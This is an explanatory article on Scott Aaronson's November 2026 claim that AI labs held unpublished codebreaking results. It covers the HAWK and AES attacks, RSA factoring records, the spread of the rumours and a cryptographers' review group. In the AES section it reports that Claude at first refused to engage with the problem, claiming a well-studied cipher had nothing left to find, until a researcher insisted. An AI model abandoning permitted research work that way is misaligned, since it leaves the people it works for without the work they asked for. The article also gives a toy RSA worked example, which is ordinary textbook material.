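# How AI labs and cryptographers answered Scott Aaronson's November 2026 claim of undisclosed codebreaking results

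## What did Scott Aaronson claim, and what does it mean to break encryption?

On 25 November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that AI labs almost certainly had unpublished results relevant to cryptography, the mathematics that protects online messages, payments and software updates. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs whose work he had been discussing, at first made no comment. At the end of the month Anthropic published papers on lattice problems, which underlie several of the newer encryption standards. On 5 December the two companies jointly confirmed that they had found other weaknesses, but declined to name the algorithms or the methods.

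Much of the alarm in those ten days arose because people understood the word "break" differently. Specialists in cryptanalysis, the study of how to defeat codes and other cryptographic schemes, may use the word for a theorem that nobody will ever run on a computer, while most other people take it to mean that a thief can get into their bank account.

### The week before the post

Aaronson is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin. He works on quantum computing and on computational complexity, the study of how many steps a problem takes to solve. From 2022 to 2024 he took leave to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI, where he designed a hidden statistical watermark for machine-written text. He later joined other former employees in an open letter asking OpenAI to declare whether it had abandoned its original nonprofit goals. He had also warned about encryption before. *More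 on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* contains his "clearest warning that I can offer in public right now" about the need to replace older encryption schemes because of quantum computers.

A series of proofs of famous theorems prompted Aaronson's claim in November 2026. On 20 November, Aaronson (2026) relayed the news, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and grew out of a question Bernhard Riemann put aside in 1859. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

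Three days later Anthropic proved a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own proof the same day. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant can be calculated in relatively few steps, and the labs proved that the permanent cannot, at least by methods built from addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026) explained in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had long treated VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

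OpenAI kept uploading papers on the evening of 24 November, while Aaronson had friends over for dinner. One was about multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, which takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method. In October, OpenAI had published a method that takes about n^(9/4) steps, and it now proved that no method can be essentially faster. Another paper settled how much work a Fourier transform takes, again by matching a method with a proof that no method can do essentially better. Engineers use Fourier transforms throughout signal processing.

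None of this breaks a code. Proofs that a problem has no fast solution are, if anything, good news for cryptographers, who need such problems. But the labs had also been producing fast methods. Earlier in the autumn, both had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the minimum time any computer needs to solve a basic problem in logic. If AI systems settle old questions in both directions, some of the answers will contradict assumptions that codes rely on. This reasoning led Aaronson to the subject of cryptography.

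### Four statements, of unequal weight

Most of Aaronson's (2026) post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, is about the new proofs. He makes four statements about cryptography in three short paragraphs towards the end.

1. He predicted that the flood of new mathematics would include new algorithms, and that "some of those algorithms will break currently deployed cryptosystems". He gave no date and named no system.
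2. He reported that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the AI labs had "one or more bombshells in that area".
3. He was "much, much less confident about the specific *nature*" of the bombshells, and would remain so until he saw details or heard directly from someone at a lab. He feared that exact statements had become garbled on their way to him.
4. He declined to discuss particular schemes. Readers whose main worry was a Bitcoin wallet, or whether ECDSA was broken, should look elsewhere: "I don’t have what you’re looking for here." (ECDSA is the method that Bitcoin, among many other systems, has used for digital signatures.)

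Anyone who had watched the Exponential Time Hypothesis fall could have made the prediction without inside knowledge, and without a date it is hard to prove wrong. The report about the labs rests on Aaronson's word, which outsiders could judge only by his record and by what followed. He cautioned that he was still waiting to hear from someone at a lab, so his information on 25 November was presumably secondhand at best.

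Aaronson's wording is also ambiguous. "That area" follows the sentence about algorithms that will break deployed systems, so a strict reading is that he was virtually certain the labs could already break something in use. But he may have meant cryptanalysis in general, which would include purely theoretical results. How well later events support his claim depends largely on which reading is used.

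Aaronson's post mentions neither RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, nor factoring large numbers, the problem behind it. Rumours that someone had found a fast way to factor were already going around. In a reply to a reader, which Wisevoter's *Scott Aaronson Says AI Labs Hold Crypto Breakthroughs* (2026) dates to 24 November, Aaronson said he had heard such rumours. Within a day, they had become mixed up with the post. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) attributed to the post a claim that OpenAI or Anthropic may have found a fast factoring method for ordinary computers. Elon Musk and others then amplified the story, and by the weekend it had become a rumour about factoring, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026).

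On 27 November, Aaronson tried to separate what he knew from the rumours he had heard. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, described a comic, imaginary phone call from a financial newsletter during his Thanksgiving dinner, asking whether the labs had broken RSA. He went further than in his earlier post and said he now had specific information that the labs would soon release "a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis", though it would bring no "imminent danger" to any system in current use. He had also heard endless rumours about what else the labs might have, including breaks that would be dangerous if real, but he had no specific information about the dangerous ones. He still took the rumours seriously because earlier ones about mathematical results at the labs had often turned out to be true, and because he thought it would be "*astonishing* good luck" if every current scheme survived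 AI mathematicians unharmed.

Within two days, the "bombshells" had become one theoretical result that Aaronson could vouch for and rumours that he could not. Some coverage missed this distinction. Wisevoter's article applied his reassurance to any breakthrough the labs might offer, although he had given it for only one result.

### What happens when a browser connects to a bank

Older codes use a single secret key, which both sides must have beforehand. A customer opening a bank's website for the first time shares no key with the bank, and the bank can't safely send one because anyone along the line may be listening. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by giving each party a matched pair of keys, one public and one secret.

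When the browser connects, it and the bank's server each generate a temporary key pair and send each other the public halves. Each side then combines its own secret half with the other's public half, and both get the same number. An eavesdropper who has seen both public halves still cannot calculate that number. The browser and server use it to make an ordinary shared key, then encrypt everything that follows with that key.

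The browser must also confirm that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. So the server signs the exchange with a long-term secret key, and the browser checks the signature with the bank's public key. The browser accepts that key because a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites, has signed it.

The effect of an attack depends on whether it defeats key exchange, which sets up a shared secret, or digital signatures. An attacker who can defeat key exchange can read private traffic, including traffic they recorded years ago. Forging signatures lets an attacker pose as a bank or send out malicious software as a genuine update, but does not let them read old messages.

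Modern encryption relies on problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. If P equalled NP, there would be no such problems of the kind cryptographers need. The caller in "Every call" concludes that a proof of P ≠ NP would make RSA safe, but Aaronson corrects him, saying that P ≠ NP is necessary for this sort of cryptography but not sufficient. In 1995 the theorist Russell Impagliazzo sketched five possible worlds to show how wide the gap is between P ≠ NP and working public-key cryptography. Nobody has proved that we don't live in the one he called Minicrypt, where codes with a shared secret key work but public-key cryptography is impossible.

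### RSA: multiplying and factoring

RSA, which dates from 1977, relies on multiplication being much easier to do than to reverse. Multiplying the primes 53 and 61 on paper takes a few seconds and gives 3233. Someone who has only 3233 must search for the two primes, and dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on finds the first of them, 53, on the sixteenth prime tried.

To make a key from these numbers, the owner publishes 3233 and a second number, 17. The owner also calculates (53 − 1) × (61 − 1) = 3120 and uses it to find the secret key, 2753, for which 17 × 2753 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3120. Anyone can encrypt the message 65 by raising it to the 17th power, dividing by 3233 and keeping the remainder, which is 2790. The owner decrypts it by raising 2790 to the power 2753 and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 3233, which is 65. To sign a message, the owner applies the secret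 number first, and others check the signature with the public one. An attacker who factors 3233 can repeat the owner's calculation to find 2753, then decrypt messages and sign as the owner.

RSA-2048 uses a number of 2,048 binary digits, or 617 ordinary ones. Trying one prime after another is hopeless at that size. The best published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, does far better, and for a number N it takes roughly

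exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. For RSA-2048 that comes to about 10³⁵. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used the company's model Claude to help factor a number of 270 digits, which is an enormous computation. By the same rough formula RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times as much work. Those who recommend key lengths rely on estimates of this kind, so a substantially better formula would matter even if nobody had yet factored anything with it.

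### Elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces factoring with another problem. It uses points on a curve of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, with coordinates restricted to whole numbers below some large prime. An addition rule combines two points into a third. Adding a public point G to itself k times gives a point K. The number k is the secret key, and K is the public key.

Computing K from k is fast because it can be done by repeated doubling. If k has 256 binary digits, it takes about 255 doublings and at most as many additions. Computing k from K is the discrete logarithm problem, and on a well-chosen curve of that size, the best published method for ordinary computers takes on the order of 2¹²⁸ steps. Elliptic-curve keys can therefore be much shorter than RSA keys that give the same protection, and engineers have come to prefer them for many purposes.

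A fast factoring method would not by itself recover an elliptic-curve key, so "the labs broke RSA" and "the labs broke Bitcoin" are separate rumours, although people often repeated them as one in late November.

### Shor's algorithm and the move to post-quantum schemes

One known algorithm defeats both. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which calculates with superposed quantum states, could factor numbers and find discrete logarithms in polynomial time. This means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Doubling the key's length then multiplies the work by a constant, whereas the work for a hard problem would grow much faster.

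A number can be factored by finding the length of a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 each share a factor with 15, which is 3 for 48 and 5 for 50. For a number the size of RSA-2048, the pattern is so long that an ordinary computer has no known way to find its length in reasonable time. A quantum computer could work on a great many powers at once and make the wrong lengths cancel out. A variant of this procedure finds discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves.

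No existing machine can do this at a useful size, and experts disagree about whether one ever will. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, pointed out that RSA is still in use thirty-two years after Shor's discovery, and held that no one has factored a number larger than 15 on a quantum computer. But the estimated size of the machine needed keeps shrinking. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, discussed a design that would need about 100,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. He had seen the draft and told the researchers to reword it because journalists would mistake "could be done" for "done".

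Because someone may be recording today's traffic to read later, it is prudent to change encryption schemes before there is a quantum computer that can break the current ones. Post-quantum schemes run on ordinary computers and are meant to resist attacks from quantum ones too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose its first such schemes in 2022 and issued standards in 2024. Several of them rely on the difficulty of lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and a typical problem is to find the grid point closest to a given spot. In two dimensions, this can be done by eye. With several hundred dimensions and only an awkward description of the grid, it appears to be very hard, though this too is unproven.

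Migration, which means replacing the cryptography in existing systems, takes years, and in 2026 it was well under way but far from finished. In a July passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because the new schemes would be severely tested while people were still choosing among them. He made an exception for the possibility that AI might undermine all the hard problems together, or that we might turn out to live in Minicrypt.

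### A theoretical weakness and a practical break

A theoretical weakness is a result showing that a scheme is easier to attack than people thought, whether or not anyone could carry out the attack. A practical break is an attack that someone could carry out on a deployed system with available machines, time and money. Shor's algorithm has been a severe theoretical weakness in RSA since 1994, but no one has yet used it to decrypt real messages.

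The missing quantum computer is only one reason a theorem may not lead to a working attack. Another is that the target may be a simplified version of the real scheme. The improved attack on the cipher AES that Anthropic published in July 2026, which Green assessed in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), was against a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher uses. Researchers study such versions to see how much security margin the full cipher has left, and an attack on one can succeed without breaking the full cipher.

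An attack on the real scheme can run in polynomial time and still be too slow to use. Suppose someone found a factoring method whose number of steps grew as the tenth power of the key length. A 2,048-bit key would take 2¹¹⁰ steps, or about 41 million years on a machine performing a billion billion steps a second. The method would be a major advance in the theory of computation, but RSA-2048 would remain as safe as before for the moment.

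Several of these obstacles applied to Anthropic's lattice result. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, gave three reasons why it posed no imminent danger: the attack needs a quantum computer, its running time has enormous constant factors, and systems that have adopted the affected schemes do not usually rely on them alone. He also warned that constants "can be and very often are improved". Cryptographers take theoretical weaknesses seriously because people refine a method once it exists, and a scheme in a satellite or a hospital scanner may have to last for decades.

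Encryption can also be broken in practice without any advance in the theory of factoring. The 270-digit factorization in September used no new algorithm, according to Newsroom America; the engineer coordinated a great deal of computing power. RSA keys of that length can therefore be broken in practice.

To assess a new result, readers therefore need to know which scheme and version it attacks, how many steps the attack takes at the key lengths in use, and what kind of machine it needs. Aaronson had none of these details to offer on 25 November, and he had told his readers so.

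### Timeline, 25 November to 5 December 2026

- 25 November: Aaronson publishes the post about "bombshells".
- 25 November: Google Research releases six AI-generated mathematics papers, which some social media accounts mistake for a break of RSA.
- 27 November: Aaronson publishes "Every call" and vouches for one coming theoretical result.
- 28 November: Wisevoter reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have neither confirmed nor denied anything.
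- 29 November: Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posts a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break.
- 30 November: Outsiders guess the title of Anthropic's unreleased lattice paper, and Aaronson explains the result and defends his earlier posts.
- End of November: Anthropic publishes the lattice papers.
- 1 December: The computer scientist Ben Recht criticizes "irresponsible rumor mongering" about AI and encryption.
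- 5 December: OpenAI and Anthropic confirm a separate set of weaknesses and withhold the algorithms and methods.

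## What had AI labs already published about breaking codes?

In the four months before Aaronson's post of 25 November, AI labs and their staff had published several results on breaking codes. Anthropic had weakened a proposed signature scheme and improved an attack on a cut-down version of a standard cipher. One of its engineers had factored a record-size number, and Google DeepMind had reported weaknesses in an old size of RSA key. None of these results was a practical break of a widely used scheme at the key lengths that current standards recommend. If Aaronson meant that the labs could already break something in current use, he was describing a different kind of result from any they had published.

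### HAWK, a candidate for standardization

In 2022 NIST asked cryptographers for additional signature schemes that would withstand attacks by quantum computers. Nine candidates reached the third round in May 2026. HAWK was the only lattice scheme among them, and it was attractive because it combined compact keys with fast signing. It had come through two years of expert review, but no product used it yet.

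On 28 July Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not generally released, had found a much better attack. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, gave the number of logic gates needed to recover a secret key, where each gate performs one elementary operation on bits. The number is written as a power of two, so adding one to the exponent doubles it.

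| Key size | Designers' estimate | New attack, proven limit | New attack, heuristic estimate | NIST's yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2^80.8 | 2¹⁴³ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 2^146.5 | 2²⁷² |

NIST's benchmark is the estimated amount of computation needed to find an AES key by trying every possible one. HAWK met it at both sizes before the attack but fell well short at both afterward.

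The proven saving for HAWK-512 is a factor of more than four trillion, but a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would still need about ten million years to carry out the 2¹⁰⁸ that remain. The heuristic estimates are much lower because they use the designers' own method of predicting how well an attack performs, rather than a proven bound. Neither column includes the work of fetching data from memory, which can be very large in attacks of this sort.

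In a blog post, Anthropic described the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The heuristic exponents fall by close to half, but the proven ones fall by only about a quarter and a third.

Straznickas and Weis also ran their attack on HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK that its designers had defined as a challenge for attackers. They recovered the secret keys of two HAWK-256 public keys, taking a few hours for each on a single server. They did not attempt HAWK-512.

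Anthropic said that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices it charges for its models. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work. In the paper's acknowledgements, Straznickas and Weis credited AI assistance with most of the mathematical discoveries and described their own role as mainly directing, organizing and verifying.

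The model, directed by someone who was not a specialist, found the last step of an attack that specialists had already begun, so its 60 hours can't fairly be compared with the two years in which human reviewers had missed the attack. Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles, cryptographers in the Netherlands, had published a partial attack in 2025, and van Gent told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that in hindsight only one modest step had been missing. The HAWK team reviewed Anthropic's paper before publication and had to help its authors properly credit some of the components.

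Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, several weeks before announcing it publicly. It also gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and posted a notice to NIST's public mailing list on the day it released the results. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn by its designers. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) dates NIST's notice of the withdrawal to 29 July, the day after the announcement.

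Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but removed much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals. None of the eight remaining candidates is a lattice scheme. The attack does not work on Falcon, a related lattice scheme that NIST is standardizing, and Anthropic wrote that it does not affect lattice cryptography in general. The lattice papers Anthropic published four months later concern a different result.

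### AES with seven of its ten rounds

The AES cipher encrypts most internet traffic once two computers share a key. AES-128, which uses 128-bit keys, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Anthropic's second July result was an attack on a seven-round version.

Anthropic reported that the new attack was 200 to 800 times as fast as the best earlier one, depending on how one measures running time. Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results*, wrote that it takes 2⁸⁹ cipher operations and that the previous record dated from 2013. The attacker must also get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. A device encrypting a billion billion blocks a second would take more than a million years to produce that much data. The attack is therefore impractical even against the weakened cipher, and the security of the full ten-round version is unchanged.

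People were less involved in finding this attack than the HAWK attack. An Anthropic researcher built software that let Claude propose and test ideas, and the model then worked for about a week, again at a cost of roughly $100,000. At first it would not engage with the problem, and its early runs ended with messages saying that such a well-studied cipher had nothing easy left to find. After the researcher set it to work on seven rounds of the cipher, it ran for three days with three substantive prompts, one of which began "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

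The count of three messages leaves out two earlier ones, in which the researcher complained that the models gave up too easily and asked why Claude wasn't attempting seven rounds. None of the five messages contained any cryptography. But a person chose the target and would not let the model abandon it, and according to Anthropic, the work would have stopped otherwise.

Two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer by training, needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, far longer than it took to find. Anyone can check the HAWK result by running the program and seeing whether it produces a key. This attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions, which is too many to run, so its speed can only be analyzed on paper. For that reason, Green was unsure how much of the speedup was real.

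### What Green and Callas made of the July results

Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, thought the two results differed greatly in quality. He called the HAWK attack "very meaningful" because HAWK had had a real chance of becoming a standard. He was most struck that the attack contained no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, a task well suited to AI systems. He described the AES attack as a small increment, but also as the sort of progress that excites scientists.

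Jon Callas, a cryptographer who co-founded the encryption company PGP Corporation, was less impressed by the attack on AES. He called it "a real result, but it's not a big deal" in a message to a cryptography mailing list, *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* (Callas, 2026), and doubted that a human could have published it. He compared the model to the dog in an old joke that plays checkers but always loses, and added that the AIs would get better.

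Callas's verdict on publishability is open to question. He compared the attack, from memory, with an older one on the full AES-256, which has longer keys, whereas Anthropic had worked on AES-128. A gain of two orders of magnitude over the 2013 record for that target is the kind cryptanalysts publish. Callas and Green did agree that nobody using AES had any reason to act. Callas's message did not assess HAWK, so his low opinion of the AES result shouldn't be applied to the HAWK result.

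Green also expected ciphers like AES to hold up well, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Public-key schemes, by contrast, need a problem with a neat structure, and cryptographers have found only a handful of suitable ones. He argued that too few people have studied those problems, even the old one behind RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attacks remain. An AI system that works through the known tools more thoroughly is therefore more likely to find new attacks on public-key schemes than on ciphers like AES.

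### Smaller results and a benchmark

Anthropic's July post also listed preliminary work on less famous ciphers. The most striking result was on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that forms part of an international standard. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos Preview's attack needed fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages and ran in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, and improved attacks on three other designs by less than tenfold. None of these results breaks a full cipher that was previously secure.

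The gain on LEA is much larger than the gain on AES, which is consistent with LEA having received less attention. Anthropic likewise wrote that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve and may contain weaknesses that models will soon be able to find.

On 20 July, researchers at Anthropic and several universities, including ETH Zurich, released CryptanalysisBench, a 191-task test of how well language models break codes. The Hacker News (2026) reported that five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes, and between six and twelve of the full-strength schemes in a harder group. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described the results as early but "definitely something to watch" in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), a post on his blog, Schneier on Security.

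Four months before Aaronson's post, Anthropic described its attacks on HAWK and AES as the strongest it had found so far. It said that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. It also wrote that researchers should consider in advance what to do if a model found a weakness with an immediate effect on real systems, and that academia, government and industry would all have to help work that out.

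### The 270-digit number

The September factorization differs in that it required no new discovery. On 19 September, Stephen Weis, who co-wrote the HAWK paper, factored RSA-896, an 896-binary-digit number from a list of challenge numbers that the company RSA once published. Weis (2026) printed the number and its two prime factors, each 135 decimal digits long, in *RSA-896*, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

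Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reported that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips that also train AI models. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, wrote that the chips would otherwise have been idle. Large AI companies are among the few who have that many spare GPUs.

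The result came amid a run of factoring records. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a number with 250 decimal digits, after several months of work on thousands of computers. That record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, posted a factor of RSA-260. Emmanuel Thomé, who had worked on the 2020 record, told Scientific American that he would expect RSA-260 to take about three times as much computing as RSA-250, and that Lu's factorization was certainly feasible.

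It is less clear whether AI helped Lu. Hall reported in the Scientific American article *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had apparently used none, but noted conflicting statements from Cognition's own AI product. The Czech technology site Root.cz credited GPUs and AI agents in its headline, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu gave few details at the time beyond a remark, perhaps a joke, about pencil and paper.

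*Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such records, lists a third number factored in 2026, RSA-270, which is easy to confuse with RSA-896 because both have 270 digits. By the site's estimate of the gap in difficulty, factoring RSA-2048 would take around a trillion GPU-years at the September rate, so the record did not endanger it.

Claude's contribution still mattered somewhat in practice, because moving specialized software to a new kind of chip normally takes experts in both. If a model makes that easier, more people can carry out attacks that were already possible in principle, and short keys become unsafe sooner than their owners may have planned.

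### Google DeepMind and 1,024-bit RSA

The next standard key length above 896 bits is 1,024. The formula for the number field sieve implies that factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, which suggests something like 900 GPU-years. A large company or a government could afford that. NIST told US agencies to stop signing with keys of this length after 2013, but such keys remain in old equipment and software.

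In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in legacy 1,024-bit RSA. Digg (2026), in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, reported that AI agents guided by human experts found them within weeks. One weakness gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1,024-bit keys in bulk.

This was the closest that the labs' published work had come by 25 November to systems that people still use. Aaronson predicted that new algorithms would break "currently deployed cryptosystems". Because 1,024-bit RSA is still deployed somewhere, a result that affects only those who ignored more than a decade of advice to upgrade would fit his wording, but it would hardly be the "bombshell" that most readers imagined.

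### No cryptography in OpenAI's October papers

In October, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, and observers remarked that none were about cryptography. One of the papers, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, came out on 6 October, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies*.

The gap in OpenAI's collection of mathematics papers doesn't show that the company had no good attack, or that it was hiding one. Its researchers might not have tried to find attacks, or might have tried and failed. They might also have had results that they were still checking or wanted to show to the people affected first. Cryptographers usually post attacks to a separate archive, as Straznickas and Weis did with the HAWK paper, so a collection of mathematics papers is an unlikely place to find them.

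The lack of a published attack is weak evidence that a lab hasn't found one. Anthropic had an attack on HAWK, a leading candidate for a US standard, from June, but the public record contained no sign of it until 28 July. Anyone who argued in early July that Anthropic had found nothing because it had published nothing would have been wrong. Labs have more reason to withhold more dangerous findings, so the lack of a paper is weakest as evidence about the kind of results that worried people in November.

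OpenAI's October collection included no attack that outsiders could examine to see what it targeted, how much computation it needed and whether it was correct. Anthropic had published two full papers and a working program. When the rumours began, people could therefore roughly judge what Anthropic's models could do to a cryptographic scheme, but for OpenAI they had to extrapolate from its mathematics. By late November, the October collection was also seven weeks old.

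## What did the labs and cryptographers say while there were only rumours?

From 25 to 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that they had unpublished codebreaking results. Cryptographers who commented then warned against believing the rumours, but did not say that the labs had found nothing. Meanwhile, Aaronson's general claim turned into a much more specific rumour, that a lab could break RSA-2048, and by 30 November a German government agency was examining it.

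### Silence, but no denial

The news site CyberScoop asked Anthropic about the rumours and about a new group of cryptographers whose website an Anthropic engineer had shared. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported on 29 November that Anthropic had not replied. The next day, according to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had commented. Reuters reported the same day that no AI lab had publicly claimed to have broken RSA-2048 (*German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked*, The Straits Times, 2026).

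Press reports from those six days give no sign that anyone asked Google about the rumours or that Google volunteered a statement. Its research division released six mathematics papers on 25 November, which fed the rumour about RSA but were not a reply to it.

Outsiders could learn very little from a company's silence, because a lab could have had reasons not to answer whether it had no attack, a purely theoretical result or a dangerous one. Even a lab with nothing to hide might hesitate to deny a false rumour, because once it had denied a few, people would take its next "no comment" as confirmation.

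Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wrote that Anthropic had privately shared its findings on lattice cryptography with several cryptographers in November. So when CyberScoop sent its question, Anthropic was probably days from publishing a result in cryptanalysis, though not one about RSA. It could truthfully have denied that this result broke RSA, but not that it had unpublished results on cryptography. ABC News, in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), later reported that unreleased models at both companies had separately found weaknesses in mathematics used to encrypt information online, so it would have been wrong to take either lab's silence in November as a denial.

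### How a general claim became a rumour about factoring

The rumours began before Aaronson's post. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a web page that started tracking the evidence on 28 November, traced them to speculation in October about the labs' mathematical results, followed by anonymous posts in November. Some people claimed that a lab had broken RSA, and others that someone had proved P = NP. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported two weeks of rumours by the time Anthropic published on 30 November, which means they started about nine days before Aaronson mentioned "bombshells".

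The rumours began before Aaronson's post, which added a respected name to them. People who already believed that a lab could factor large numbers read the post as confirmation.

The BigGo Finance article that wrongly credited Aaronson with a claim about fast factoring also identified Google Research's six papers as a likely source of the RSA rumour. The papers concerned the number field sieve, the best published factoring method, whose running time mathematicians had estimated using plausible but unproven assumptions. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, explained that the papers removed those assumptions. They established how long the existing method takes and did not offer a faster one, so they gave no reason to change the recommended lengths of RSA keys.

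A large AI lab had used AI to prove that a familiar factoring method is as fast as everyone had assumed, which doesn't help an attacker. The confusion was understandable, because the proof concerned factoring and came on the same day that Aaronson wrote that labs had undisclosed results about cryptography.

On 26 November, Nature published an article by Davide Castelvecchi on the rumours. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) quoted the article's explanation of polynomial time accurately, but overstated the point by describing polynomial time as a benchmark for what can feasibly be broken. MIT Technology Review was more careful. It warned that even a polynomial-time factoring algorithm might need an impractical amount of computing, and Newsroom America included that warning in its coverage.

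Aaronson clarified on 27 November that the one result he could vouch for put no deployed system in imminent danger, but the story kept growing. The Guardian covered it on 28 November. According to *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), by Hu Dingkun of the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), Aaronson told the Guardian there were solid rumours that AI models had made progress on mathematical problems connected to encryption. The Guardian thought that hackers might soon find it easier to read bank transactions, diplomatic cables and private email.

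Those examples fit the dangerous rumours, about which Aaronson had no specific information, much better than they fit the theoretical result. The Guardian did point out, as Otto noted, that no company had announced anything confirming the rumours. But a reader who saw only the headlines would have had trouble telling that Aaronson's confidence in the theoretical result was quite different from his confidence in the rumours.

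### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

On 29 November Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had co-written the HAWK paper and factored RSA-896, posted a link on X to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group describes itself as cryptographers who aim to review advances in cryptanalysis and help people deal with them. Its members offer advice on disclosing a break, communicating with those affected, and planning so that systems can withstand one.

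The website listed 21 members.

| Where they work | Members |
|---|---|
| US universities | Dan Boneh (Stanford), Matthew Green (Johns Hopkins), Nadia Heninger (UC San Diego, also Inria Saclay), Aayush Jain (Carnegie Mellon), Yael Tauman Kalai (MIT), Huijia (Rachel) Lin (Washington), Daniele Micciancio (UC San Diego), Chris Peikert (Michigan), Noah Stephens-Davidowitz (Cornell), Stefano Tessaro (Washington), Justin Thaler (Georgetown, also the investment firm a16z), Eran Tromer (Boston University), Vinod Vaikuntanathan (MIT, also RESI and Duality Technologies), Ryan Williams (MIT) |
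| Universities and institutes in Europe and Asia | Divesh Aggarwal (National University of Singapore), Alessandro Chiesa (EPFL), Giacomo Fenzi (EPFL), Alexander May (Ruhr University Bochum), Phong Nguyen (Inria Paris and ENS/PSL) |
| Industry | Vadim Lyubashevsky (IBM Research), Jonathan Rouach (QEDIT and ZKProof.org) |

The members serve in a personal capacity, so their universities and companies have not endorsed the group's work. None of them lists an AI lab as an affiliation. At least a third have worked extensively on lattices, including Peikert, Micciancio and Lyubashevsky. Others know RSA well, such as Heninger, who was on the team that factored RSA-250 in 2020. The group could therefore assess an attack on either kind of scheme, and outsiders could not safely infer from the names which kind it was expecting.

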